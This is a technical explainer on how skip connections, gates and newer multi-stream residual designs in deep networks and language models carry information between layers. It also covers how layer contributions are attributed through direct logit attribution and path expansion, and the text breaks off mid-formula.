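# Tracing information through skip connections and gates in deep networks

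## Skip connections, gates and three meanings of information flow

A deep neural network turns an input into an output through successive steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, called the state vector, and outputs another. In an image classifier, the first state vector holds pixel values and the last yields a score for each class. In a language model, every token (a word or a piece of a word) has its own state vector, and a token's final state vector yields a probability for each possible next token. Training adjusts the numbers inside the layers, called weights, using the gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes as each weight changes.

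Most deep networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input around that layer's computation to later layers. Some also have gates, which are learned multipliers, usually functions of the input, that scale a signal. Together, skip connections and gates determine how much of an early layer's result is still present when a late layer uses it. This matters to anyone who wants to trace where a model's answer came from, or to monitor or restrict what passes through the model.

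### From plain networks to residual networks

In a plain network, which has no skip connections, each layer computes y = H(x), and the new state y replaces the old state x. Up to about 2014, this worked for networks of up to 20 to 30 layers but not for deeper ones. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The 18-layer network misclassified 27.94% of the validation images and the 34-layer network 28.54%. Overfitting cannot explain this, because the deeper network also did worse on the training data. A lack of capacity cannot explain it either, because the deeper network could perform exactly as well as the shallower one by copying its 18 layers and having the other 16 pass their input on unchanged, but training failed to find that solution.

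Kaiming He and colleagues doubted the usual explanation, vanishing gradients, in which the training signal shrinks towards zero on its way back through many layers. Their networks normalised the signal at every layer, and the gradients they measured had healthy sizes. Training for three times as many steps did not help. They conjectured that deep plain networks converge exponentially slowly, but did not determine why.

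One remedy had already appeared in May 2015. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, replaced the plain layer by

y = T(x) ⊙ H(x) + (1 − T(x)) ⊙ x

where H(x) is the ordinary layer and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. T(x), the transform gate, holds one value between 0 and 1 for each coordinate of the state. Where T is near 0 the coordinate passes through almost unchanged, and where T is near 1 the layer overwrites it. The factor 1 − T(x) is the carry gate. The network computes T from the same input, as σ(Wx + b), where the sigmoid σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1 without ever reaching either end.

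The design came from long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network from the 1990s that processes a sequence step by step and carries a memory cell from each step to the next. Gates regulate how much new content enters the cell and, in later versions, how much old content stays. Srivastava and colleagues applied the same mechanism to successive layers instead of successive time steps. They also borrowed the LSTM practice of initially biasing the gates towards keeping existing content. With b = −3, for example, T begins near 0.05, so an untrained highway network mostly copies its input.

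*Training Very Deep Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015), a fuller account from two months later, compared plain and highway networks of 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers on handwritten digits. The comparison used about 5,000 weights per layer in both types and 100 random hyperparameter settings for each. Plain networks did very well at 10 and 20 layers but got worse at greater depths. The 100-layer highway network had a final training loss less than a hundredth of the plain 100-layer network's, which showed that networks this deep could be trained. The experiment did not show that the extra depth was useful, because the 100-layer highway network did only about as well as those with 10 and 20 layers.

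Evidence of usefulness came in December with the residual layer, which has no gate at all:

y = x + F(x)

F is the branch, a stack of two or three ordinary layers, and the branch's output is added to an unchanged copy of the input. If a layer should leave its input unchanged, training only has to push F to zero, which He and colleagues expected to be easier than learning to copy. With residual connections, which add no weights, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, compared with 27.88% for the 18-layer one. Networks of up to 152 layers did better still. The branches also had smaller outputs than the corresponding plain layers, and smaller again in deeper networks, so each layer of a very deep residual network changes the state only a little.

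### The shortcut comparison of 2016

The same group directly tested whether the gates helped or hurt. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) took a 110-layer residual network with 54 residual units, changed the skip path of every unit, and retrained the network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Each figure below is the median test error of five runs, and "failed" means an error above 20%. The gate is g(x) = σ(Wx + b), and the bias is the starting value of b.

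| Variant | Factor on the skip path | Factor on the branch | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual layer | 1 | 1 | 6.61% |
| No skip path | 0 | 1 | failed |
| Constant scaling of the skip path | 0.5 | 1 | failed |
| Constant scaling of both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.35% |
| Highway gates, bias 0 to −5 | 1 − g(x) | g(x) | failed |
| Highway gates, bias −6 | 1 − g(x) | g(x) | 8.70% |
| Highway gates, bias −7 | 1 − g(x) | g(x) | 9.81% |
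| Gate on the skip path only, bias 0 | 1 − g(x) | 1 | 12.86% |
| Gate on the skip path only, bias −6 | 1 − g(x) | 1 | 6.91% |
| Learned linear map (1×1 convolution) | matrix | 1 | 12.22% |
| Random dropout of half the signal | 0 or 1 at random | 1 | failed |

The explanation that He and colleagues gave is a short piece of algebra. Apply the residual layer repeatedly, from layer l up to a deeper layer L, and the state becomes

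x_L = x_l + F(x_l) + F(x_{l+1}) + … + F(x_{L−1})

An unscaled skip connection carries the earlier state forward with a factor of exactly 1, and one part of the gradient travels back with the same factor. If every unit multiplies the skip path by a factor λ, both factors become the product of all the λs. With λ = 0.5 in each of 54 units, that product is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, so almost nothing gets through along the skip path. If the bias alone sets the gate, a gate whose bias starts at −6 multiplies the skip path by about 0.9975 per unit, which leaves about 87% after 54 units.

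Lack of capacity is again unlikely to be the cause. A network with a gate only on the skip path can represent everything the ungated network can by holding the gate open, yet its training error was higher. He and colleagues concluded that the multipliers made optimisation harder.

The product of factors does not explain every row of the table. By the same arithmetic, highway gates with a bias of −5 initially let about 70% of the signal through all 54 units, yet they still failed. Gates change during training, and a highway gate that opens the skip path also closes the branch. The difference between 6.91% and 6.61% is also small, since repeated runs of the same baseline in the earlier paper had a standard deviation of 0.16 points. Depth matters too, as learned linear maps on the skip path did no harm in the 34-layer network of 2015. The table is best read as a historical result about convolutional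 image classifiers, which set the default for the following decade. Work on gates continued, and Savarese and Mazza (2016), in *Learning Identity Mappings with Residual Gates*, gave each layer a single learned scalar gate. They reported that a network trained on handwritten digits kept over 90% of its performance after they removed half of its layers at random. Several language-model designs of the 2020s have put learned weights back on the path between layers.

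### The transformer block

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation and adopted the residual connection in its design. In most language models, a transformer block has two sublayers, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), each with its own residual connection.

Attention moves content between tokens. Learned matrices turn each token's state into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

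Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

with d the length of a key. Several such units, the heads, run in parallel. In a language model a mask limits each token to itself and the tokens before it. The MLP, by contrast, treats every token separately. In the original version it computes max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, which expands a state of 512 numbers to 2,048 and brings it back to 512.

Each block also contains layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. Its position matters a good deal for tracing. Vaswani and colleagues normalised after the addition, LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)), so every sublayer rescales everything that earlier sublayers have put on the skip path. *Learning Deep Transformer Models for Machine Translation* (2019) points out that the alternative, x + Sublayer(LayerNorm(x)),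 normalises only the sublayer's input and leaves the skip path untouched. Kaiming He and colleagues had seen the same contrast in image networks in 2016. The error of their 110-layer network rose from 6.61% to 8.17% with normalisation after the addition, and fell to 6.37% with normalisation and activation at the front of the branch. Since GPT-2 in 2019, most language models have normalised first.

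In such a model, the state of a token after any number of blocks is the sum of the token's embedding (its starting vector) and the outputs of all attention and MLP sublayers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named this sum the residual stream. A sublayer reads from the stream by applying a linear map to it, and writes to the stream by adding a vector. The stream itself computes nothing, so what one sublayer writes stays there until a later one writes something that cancels it.

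Each sublayer first normalises its input, dividing by a quantity that depends on the whole state, so reading from the stream is linear only when that quantity is held fixed. Elhage and colleagues set this aside and worked mainly with models of at most two layers and no MLPs. The stream also has too few dimensions to keep every unit's output separate. One MLP typically has four times as many hidden units as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many units have written to the stream as it has dimensions.

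### Three places for a gate

The word "gate" covers multipliers that do very different things, depending on where they sit.

A gate on the skip path gives y = g(x) ⊙ x + F(x). When the gate closes at a coordinate, it erases everything earlier layers wrote there, and the effects of gates multiply from layer to layer.

A gate on a branch's output gives y = x + g(x) ⊙ F(x). When the gate closes, the layer adds nothing and x passes through unchanged. The highway layer has gates on both the skip path and the branch, and couples them so that adding new content to a coordinate removes some of the old.

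A gate inside a branch acts before the branch has produced its output. The common case is the gated MLP. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several versions, of which the one called SwiGLU has become standard:

MLP(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊙ xV) W₂, with Swish(z) = z · σ(z)

*Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) sets out the usual terminology, in which W is the gate projection, V the up projection and W₂ the down projection. A gate value of zero removes one hidden unit from the sum that the MLP adds to the stream, but leaves the skip path unchanged. Because W₂ mixes the hidden units, no gate value corresponds to a single coordinate of the stream. Swish grows without limit for large positive inputs and dips slightly below zero for negative ones, so a gate value is not a fraction between 0 (closed) and 1 (open).

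Shazeer cut the hidden width from 3,072 to 2,048 to offset the parameters added by the third matrix, and found a log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 1.636 for SwiGLU against 1.677 for the ordinary MLP. Shorter runs of the same models had varied by about 0.01 or less. A version with no activation function, which just multiplies two projections together, reached 1.648. Most of the gain therefore came from the multiplication, and in that version the two projections play the same role, so neither can be identified as the gate. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families adopted SwiGLU, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) notes, but *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) says the reasons for its success are poorly understood.

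### What "information flows from A to B" can mean

The claim that information flows from an early layer to a late one can mean any of three things, and each requires its own measurement.

**Contribution** is the part of a later state or output attributed to one earlier write when that state or output is expressed as a sum of terms. This attribution is simple in a residual stream because the state is already a sum.

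**Decodability** is how well a separate decoder, such as a small classifier trained for the purpose, can read a property from a state, whether or not the model uses that property.

**Causal effect** is the change in the model's output when an experimenter alters a state, path or gate during the forward pass, the computation from input to output. The simplest such experiment is ablation, in which the experimenter removes a component or signal, or replaces it with zero or an average, and compares the output with the intact model's. Srivastava and colleagues did this to highway networks by setting all the transform gates in one layer to zero, which forced the layer to copy its input.

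A network small enough to work out by hand shows how far the three can diverge. Let the input be a sign s, either +1 or −1, and let the stream hold two numbers, both zero at the start. Layer 1 writes (2s, s). Layer 2 reads the first number and writes its negative back. The output is the first number of the final state. For s = +1:

| | First number (the output) | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
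| Layer 1 writes | +2 | +1 |
| Layer 2 writes | −2 | 0 |
| Final state | 0 | +1 |

Layer 1 contributes +2 to the output, and no other term is larger in magnitude. The sign can be decoded perfectly from the final state because the second number equals it. Yet layer 1 has no causal effect on the output when layer 2 is free to respond. If layer 1's write is replaced by zeros, layer 2 has nothing to cancel and writes zero, so the output is still 0. If the experimenter removes layer 1's write but holds layer 2's at its recorded value of −2, the output changes from 0 to −2. A causal effect therefore also depends on what else is held fixed.

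Small changes to the network produce other disagreements. If we remove the second number, layer 1 still contributes +2, but the final state is zero for either sign, so nothing can be decoded from it. If instead layer 1 writes (0, s) and layer 2 adds the second number to the first, layer 1's own term in the output is zero. Removing layer 1 still changes the output from s to 0, because layer 1 affects the output only through layer 2.

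Trained transformers may well contain cancelling layers of this kind. Elhage and colleagues found hints of them in the weights. Some MLP units have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, and some attention heads that attend mainly to the current token seem to write the negative of what they read. The researchers suggested that such parts free up room in a crowded stream. They added that the deletion may happen only under certain conditions, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

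## Writing down the update rule of the model at hand

Contribution, decodability and causal effect all refer to a path through the model, and that path differs among recent language models. An analysis therefore starts from the update rule, the formula that updates the skip path after each sublayer. The rule multiplies states and writes by weights. A designer may fix these weights, training may set them once for all inputs, or the model may compute them for each token. In all the designs below, once the weights are known, a later sublayer reads a weighted sum of earlier writes. Each write's coefficient is the total factor multiplying it when the later sublayer reads it.

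We use the same notation for every design and number the sublayers from 1. Sublayer l reads a vector r_l of d numbers and writes w_l = F_l(r_l), where F_l includes the normalisation of its input. We treat the token's embedding as write zero, w_0. Each update rule applies to one token at a time.

### A single stream

Most language models still use the additive stream:

x_{l+1} = x_l + w_l, with x_1 = w_0 and r_l = x_l

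Repeating the step gives x_L = w_0 + w_1 + … + w_{L−1}. The designer fixes every coefficient at 1 for every token and depth.

A highway network shows how a multiplier on the skip path changes these coefficients. Suppose the transform gate T equals 0.1 at every layer and coordinate, so each layer keeps 0.9 of the old state and adds 0.1 of its own output. After 50 layers, the coefficient of the network's input is 0.9^50 ≈ 0.005, compared with 1 in an additive stream. The last layer's output has a coefficient of 0.1, the output of layer 40 has 0.1 × 0.9^10 ≈ 0.035, and all the coefficients add up to 1. The state is still a weighted sum, but recent layers have much larger coefficients than early ones.

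The 0.5% applies only to the direct copy of the input. The input's content may well survive in the layers' writes, because every layer computed its output from the input or from something derived from it. In the additive stream, the input keeps a coefficient of 100%, but a late sublayer may still be unable to make much use of it because 50 other writes have been added to it.

A transformer that normalises after the addition has a multiplier on the skip path too, although it has no gate there. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, work out its size. Apart from the learned scale and shift, the normalisation multiplies both the old state and the new write by

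1 / √(σ_x² + σ_w² + 2σ_xw)

where σ_x and σ_w are the standard deviations of the state and the write, and σ_xw is their covariance. If both standard deviations are 1 and the covariance is zero, the factor is 1/√2, and twelve sublayers reduce a coefficient to 1/64.

### Why designers left the plain sum

Normalising before the sublayer avoids this decay, but then nothing shortens the stream, which tends to grow with depth. If 100 sublayers write vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, their sum is ten times as long as any one of them. The next sublayer normalises the sum before using it, which leaves each earlier write at about a tenth of the total length. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, call this effect dilution. The Qwen Team (2026), in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, points out that a feature written early has to remain detectable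 among everything written after it. Dilution also means that a late sublayer has to write a long vector to change the state noticeably.

Zhu and colleagues describe a related symptom, representation collapse, in which the states of neighbouring deep layers become so similar that further layers add little. They found that the inputs to successive layers were much less similar when they replaced the residual connections in OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, with their own design. They describe a trade-off in where to put the normalisation, since placing it before the sublayer makes collapse more likely and placing it after the addition brings back vanishing gradients.

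The other motive for keeping several streams, given in *xHC* (2026), is that a single stream restricts how much can pass between layers. Lengthening that stream would enlarge every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *mHC* that parallel streams avoid this, because each sublayer still receives an input of the usual length d.

The Qwen Team tested width almost on its own. Its variant had several streams, one learned read weight per stream in each block, and writes that went to one stream at a time in rotation. The variant needed no extra matrix multiplication, yet it lowered the training loss of a 25-billion-parameter model by roughly 0.01. (Loss here is the average error in predicting the next token.)

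### Hyper-connections

Zhu and colleagues, at ByteDance, keep n streams side by side, typically four. The streams form the rows of a matrix X_l with n rows and d columns, and all rows begin as copies of the embedding. Each sublayer then works in three steps:

r_l = a_lᵀ X_l

w_l = F_l(r_l)

X_{l+1} = M_l X_l + b_l w_l

The vector a_l holds n read weights, which combine the streams into one input. The vector b_l holds n write weights, which set the share of the output that each stream receives. M_l is the n × n mixing matrix, whose entry in row j and column k is the amount of stream k that passes into stream j. After the last sublayer, the model adds the streams and predicts the next token from the sum.

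Published descriptions use different symbols for these weights, and the Qwen Team's H_mix is the read, not the mixing matrix:

| Role | Here | Zhu and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Qwen Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | a | A_m | H^pre | H_mix |
| Write | b | B | H^post | H_combine |
| Mixing | M | A_r, transposed | H^res | H_res |

In the static version, training sets the weights once. There are n(n + 2) weights per sublayer, or 768 in a 16-layer model with four streams. The dynamic version adds a part that the model computes for each token. To do this, the model normalises X_l, multiplies it by a learned matrix, applies tanh (which maps any number to between −1 and 1) and scales the result by a small learned factor. Training begins with M as the identity matrix, every write weight at 1, and each sublayer reading a single stream. All streams then hold the same sum, and the network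 computes exactly what an additive network would.

The number of streams mattered more than having learned weights. After 500 billion training tokens, OLMo-1B had a validation loss of 2.811 with ordinary residual connections and 2.819 with dynamic hyper-connections on a single stream. The loss was 2.802 with two streams, 2.781 with four and 2.778 with eight.

Applying the rule repeatedly gives

X_L = (M_{L−1} ⋯ M_1) X_1 + Σ_i (M_{L−1} ⋯ M_{i+1}) b_i w_i

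where i runs from 1 to L − 1 and an empty product counts as the identity. Each write therefore has n coefficients in the later state, one per stream, and the read weights a_L combine these into a single number for sublayer L. Zhu and colleagues used this expansion to convert a trained model's hyper-connections into a table with one weight for every pair of an earlier and a later layer.

### Doubly stochastic mixing

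The products of mixing matrices in this formula can grow or shrink without limit, whereas the products of carry factors in a highway network can only shrink, because each factor is below 1. Xie and colleagues at DeepSeek trained a 27-billion-parameter model with hyper-connections, and its loss jumped at around 12,000 steps. They measured amplification by the largest absolute row sum of the multiplied matrices, which bounds the growth of the forward signal, and by the largest column sum, which bounds the growth of the gradient. Both should be close to 1, but the measured amplification peaked at about 3,000.

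Zhu and colleagues had reported no loss spikes in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the problem may appear only at larger scale or under different training settings. Despite the problem, the 27-billion-parameter model beat the version with plain residual connections on all eight benchmarks in the comparison.

Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) keep the rule but restrict M_l to doubly stochastic matrices, which have no negative entries and whose rows and columns each sum to one. Each new stream is therefore a weighted average of the old ones, so no coordinate can exceed its largest absolute value among the old streams. Because the columns also sum to one, mixing passes on each old stream in full and preserves the average over all streams. Mixing also cannot increase the total length of the state, since the spectral norm of M_l (the largest factor by which it can stretch a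 vector) is at most 1. The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so these limits hold for mixing across any number of layers.

A small case shows what the constraint preserves and what it allows to fade. Let two streams hold u and v, and let every layer mix them with

M = [[0.9, 0.1], [0.1, 0.9]]

The new streams are 0.9u + 0.1v and 0.1u + 0.9v. Their sum is still u + v, but their difference is 0.8(u − v). About 11% of the original difference remains after ten steps, and about 0.0014% after fifty. If a sublayer writes only to the first stream, the write's coefficients in the two streams start at 1 and 0, then become 0.9 and 0.1 after one step and about 0.55 and 0.45 after ten. The sum of the streams still contains the whole write, but the write is now split almost evenly between them. Xie and colleagues consider this blending an advantage because it fuses features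 across streams. A trained mixing matrix need not blend so steadily, since it varies by layer and token, and a doubly stochastic matrix can also swap streams without blending them.

The constraint applies to the mixing and leaves the accumulation of writes alone. With exact column sums, the average of the streams obeys

m_{l+1} = m_l + b̄_l w_l

where b̄_l is the mean of the write weights. This is an additive stream with weighted writes, which can grow with depth like any other, so mHC does not by itself remove dilution.

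In mHC the model computes all three sets of weights per token from the whole normalised state, again adding a learned static part. A sigmoid keeps the read weights between 0 and 1, and twice a sigmoid keeps the write weights between 0 and 2. For the mixing matrix, the Sinkhorn–Knopp procedure exponentiates the entries to make them positive, then rescales columns and rows in turn until both sum to one. Xie and colleagues stop after 20 rounds, which leaves the column sums slightly different from one. Over many layers the measured gain reached about 1.6. An analyst should therefore record the matrices instead of assuming that they conserve the average exactly.

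### Streams that do not mix

The simplest way to prevent amplification is to fix M_l as the identity. *GHC* (2026) calls this variant identity hyper-connections:

X_{l+1} = X_l + b_l w_l

Each stream is now an accumulator of its own. A write enters stream c with the coefficient b_{l,c}, and that coefficient never changes afterwards.

The Gated Residual of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also leaves the streams unmixed and puts more machinery into the read. (The Qwen Team calls the streams "branches".) With R_c as stream c, the rule is

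r_l = (1/n) Σ_c G_c ⊙ RMSNorm(R_c)

R_c ← R_c + s_c w_l

RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain γ_c. The read gate G_c has a value between 0 and 1 for each coordinate of stream c. To compute these values, the model stacks all the normalised streams into one vector, compresses it to d/8 numbers, expands it again and applies a sigmoid. The write gate s_c is a single number between 0 and 2 for each stream. The model computes both kinds of gate separately for each token and sublayer.

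The read gate acts on the branch's input and the write gate on its output, so the skip path has no gate. A closed read gate hides a coordinate from one sublayer but leaves it in the stream for every later one, whereas a closed highway carry gate would erase it permanently. Each Gated Residual stream is therefore exactly the embedding plus a weighted sum of writes. The vector a sublayer reads is also a weighted sum, but with a separate coefficient for every coordinate.

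The Qwen Team dropped the mixing matrix because it brought no significant improvement once the read and write were expressive enough. Removing it also saves a full pass over the stored streams in every block and eliminates a possible source of instability. In a preliminary test by Xie and colleagues, by contrast, the mixing matrix accounted for 0.022 of a total loss reduction of 0.027. But they added it before the learned read and write weights, while the Qwen Team considered it last. If the components can partly substitute for one another, whichever is added first accounts for most of the improvement, and the two results are compatible.

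### Attention residuals

Chen and colleagues, of the Kimi Team, tackled dilution by giving up the running sum. In full attention residuals (AttnRes), the model keeps every earlier write, and each sublayer reads its own mixture of them:

r_l = Σ_i α_{l,i} w_i, with i from 0 to l − 1

α_{l,i} = exp(q_l · RMSNorm(w_i)) / Σ_j exp(q_l · RMSNorm(w_j))

*Depth Memory* (2026) and *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) both give the rule in this form, which is ordinary attention applied over depth instead of over tokens. Each sublayer has one learned query vector q_l, but the weights α_{l,i} still differ from token to token because the writes do.

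The normalisation inside the exponential stops a long write from getting a high score through length alone. But the write enters the mixture at its full length, so a long write with a modest weight can still dominate.

This rule contains no product over layers, so sublayer 21 can give write 3 a large weight even if sublayer 20 gives it a weight near zero. Raschka notes in *attention residuals* that training starts with all queries at zero, which gives every available source the same weight. The sublayer's own normalisation then cancels the common factor, so the network initially computes the same function as one with an additive stream. Any gain must therefore come from the selection it learns.

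Storing every write takes a lot of memory in a deep model. Block AttnRes divides the sublayers into consecutive blocks and replaces the outputs of each completed block with their sum (*Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, 2026). A sublayer attends to the embedding, the sums of completed blocks and the partial sum of its own block. According to Raschka, the large experiments use about eight blocks. Each sublayer still reads a weighted sum of earlier writes, but all writes within a block share one weight, so the weights cannot distinguish between them.

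An analyst needs a model's code or equations to determine which update rule it follows, because models with similar names can follow different rules. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) describes the sources in AttnRes as cumulative sums. This description fits the partial sums of the block version but not the full version, where each source is a single sublayer's output. The paper's own variant follows a third rule, which keeps the running sum and adds a softmax-weighted mixture to it.

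### The coefficients side by side

The table gives the coefficient of write i when a later sublayer L reads it. The coefficient includes normalisation only for the Gated Residual, where normalisation is part of the read. In the other designs, the sublayer normalises its input after the read.

| Design | Who sets the weights | Coefficient of write i |
|---|---|---|
| Additive stream | Designer | 1 |
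| Highway layer | Model, per input | T_i times all later factors (1 − T) |
| Static hyper-connections | Training, once | a_Lᵀ M_{L−1} ⋯ M_{i+1} b_i |
| Dynamic hyper-connections | Training, plus a per-token part | The same product |
| mHC | Training, plus a per-token part | The same product, with M nearly doubly stochastic |
| Identity hyper-connections | Training, with or without a per-token part | a_Lᵀ b_i |
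| Gated Residual | Model, per token | (1/n) Σ_c G_c γ_c s_{i,c} / rms(R_c), for each coordinate |
| Full AttnRes | Model, per token, from a learned query | α_{L,i} |
| Block AttnRes | Model, per token, from a learned query | The weight of the block that contains i |

If the model computes weights per token, the sum is exact only for the forward pass that produced those weights. The weights depend on the state, which includes the write under study, so ablating that write also changes the weights on all the other writes.

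### Matched comparisons of loss

The Qwen Team compared several of these designs under its own training recipe, using models with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token, trained on 560 billion tokens. All the multi-stream versions had four streams. The accuracy column shows the average over nine benchmarks.

| Design | Training loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Additive stream | 1.617 | 50.91% |
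| mHC, static weights | 1.596 | 52.49% |
| mHC, per-token weights | 1.594 | 54.47% |
| Gated Residual | 1.590 | 54.66% |

Several streams with fixed learned weights account for most of the fall in loss. Computing the weights per token lowers the loss by only another 0.002 but adds 1.98 points of accuracy, more than the 1.58 points from the fixed-weight streams. The per-token weights would seem barely worthwhile if judged by loss alone. The last two rows are close, and the Qwen Team calls the two designs comparable at this scale.

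A separate comparison used 28-layer models, which have 56 sublayers. The last column shows the loss after adding GatedNorm, a learned gate on each coordinate of a sublayer's normalised input.

| Design | Loss | Loss with GatedNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Additive stream | 1.789 | 1.787 |
| Block AttnRes, 4 sublayers per block | 1.773 | 1.768 |
| Block AttnRes, 2 sublayers per block | 1.770 | 1.766 |
| Full AttnRes | 1.762 | 1.758 |
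| Gated Residual | – | 1.762 |

The Qwen Team describes full AttnRes and the Gated Residual as tied at a loss of 1.762. But the Gated Residual already has a gate like GatedNorm's built into its read, so it is fairer to compare it with AttnRes plus GatedNorm, whose loss is 0.004 lower. That margin is small, and the table gives no spread over repeated runs. Full AttnRes also has to keep all earlier outputs in memory, while the Gated Residual keeps four streams at any depth. The Gated Residual had a lower loss than block AttnRes, which uses less memory than full AttnRes, both here and in a 48-layer test (1.707 against 1.711).

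Both comparisons come from the developer of one of the competing designs. Results from elsewhere are consistent with them on the additive stream. At 27 billion parameters, Xie and colleagues found that mHC gave a final loss 0.021 lower than plain residual connections, with 6.7% more training time. Chen and colleagues used AttnRes in a 48-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and reported better results on every task they evaluated.

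### Which large models use which design

The developers of three large models from 2026 name the design in their own documents. They include Kimi (2026), in its announcement of Kimi K3, and Yandex, in its technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026).

| Model | Parameters | Skip path |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion, 6 billion active per token, plus 51 billion in embedding tables | Gated Residual with four streams |
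| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Attention residuals |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base | 80 billion, about 3 billion active per token | Attention residuals |

All three models also have a second path with an update rule of its own, which runs from token to token. Many of their attention sublayers are recurrent: they compress the preceding text into a memory of fixed size and update it at each token. Kimi K3 and the Yandex model use Kimi Delta Attention, which, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), combines targeted edits to the memory with a learned forget gate for each channel. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers. For token t its rule is

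S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

S is the memory matrix, k_t and v_t are the token's key and value, and α_t and β_t are gates between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the token's state. The factor α_t shrinks everything already in memory, and the bracket removes part of what the memory held under the same key. The α_t factors therefore multiply across tokens, as gates do across layers in a highway network. If α_t stays at 0.9, at most 0.5% of what one token wrote is left in that layer's memory 50 tokens later.

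## Splitting a state into the contributions of earlier layers

In an additive stream with N sublayers, a token's final state is the plain sum

x = w_0 + w_1 + … + w_N

and any quantity that depends linearly on x splits into one term per write. Most methods for crediting a language model's output to particular layers start from this sum, which is exact for the forward pass that produced it. But it does not give the effect of removing a write. The later sublayers computed their own writes from a state that contained it, and in many language models they partly undo what they read.

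### Direct logit attribution

To predict the next token, a model normalises the final state and takes its dot product with a learned output direction u_v for each token v in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the resulting scores, called logits, into probabilities. The difference between two logits determines the ratio of the two probabilities, so a difference of 1 makes one token about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

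Leaving the normalisation aside for the moment, the logit of v is

u_v · x = u_v · w_0 + u_v · w_1 + … + u_v · w_N

Direct logit attribution computes these terms, usually for the difference between two logits. It can also split a sublayer's term into smaller ones. An attention sublayer's write is the sum of its heads' writes, and in most models an MLP's write is the sum of its hidden units' writes, so each head and hidden unit can have its own term.

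Each term measures only a component's direct effect on the output. Suppose an early head marks the subject of a sentence as plural, and a later head reads the mark and raises the logit of "are". If the mark is orthogonal to the output directions, the early head's term is zero and the decomposition attributes the whole effect to the later head.

### Multiplying out the weights

Elhage and colleagues followed the indirect routes too, by a method they call path expansion. In a transformer with one attention layer, no MLP and no normalisation, the logits at token t are

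logits_t = W_U W_E e_t + Σ_h Σ_s A_h(t, s) W_U W_h W_E e_s

Here e_s is the one-hot vector for token s, W_E holds the embeddings and W_U holds the output directions. A_h(t, s) is head h's attention weight from token t to token s, and W_h is the product of the head's value and output matrices. The first term, the direct path, depends only on the current token, so it can capture little more than which tokens tend to follow it, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each remaining term gives the effect of one attended token through one head.

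A second layer adds terms for pairs of heads, in which the later head moves what the earlier one wrote. With twelve heads per layer, the expansion has one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through two. Elhage and colleagues tested whether the pairs mattered in a small two-layer model by running it several times. They recorded the attention patterns in the first run and reused them in all later runs. In the second run they saved each head's output but added zeros to the stream in its place, so the loss reflected the direct path alone. In the third they added the outputs saved in the second, which allowed paths through one head, and in the fourth they added the outputs saved in the third, which allowed paths through two. The pairs lowered the loss only a little.

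Reusing recorded attention patterns makes the logits a linear function of the tokens, but it leaves out why a head attended where it did, which can hide an essential component. The same model contained induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. They can do this only because a first-layer head writes into each token's state which token came before it. This first-layer head affects the output by changing where the induction heads attend, so an expansion with fixed attention attributes almost none of the output to it.

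A related calculation needs no input at all. The product of one component's write matrix with another's read matrix shows how much of what the first can write the second can read. Elhage and colleagues summarise it as

‖W_read W_write‖ / (‖W_read‖ ‖W_write‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, and they subtract the value expected for random matrices of the same shapes. The measure suits attention heads, which often read only 64 or 128 dimensions of a much larger stream and so can easily miss each other's writes. A high value means that two heads can communicate, and only a forward pass can show whether they do so on a given text. The calculation is also easy to get wrong. The original diagram for the two-layer model showed a single first-layer head feeding the later ones, but the code had applied a shortcut that is valid for eigenvalues and not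 for norms. The corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also read from a second first-layer head.

The expansion cannot continue through an MLP, because applying its activation function to a sum is not the same as applying it to each term and adding the results. Attribution graphs, which extend the idea to large models, replace the MLPs with trained approximations.

### What freezing the normalisation assumes

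The final normalisation also fails to split over a sum. With RMSNorm, the logit of v is

Σ_i (γ ⊙ u_v) · w_i / rms(x)

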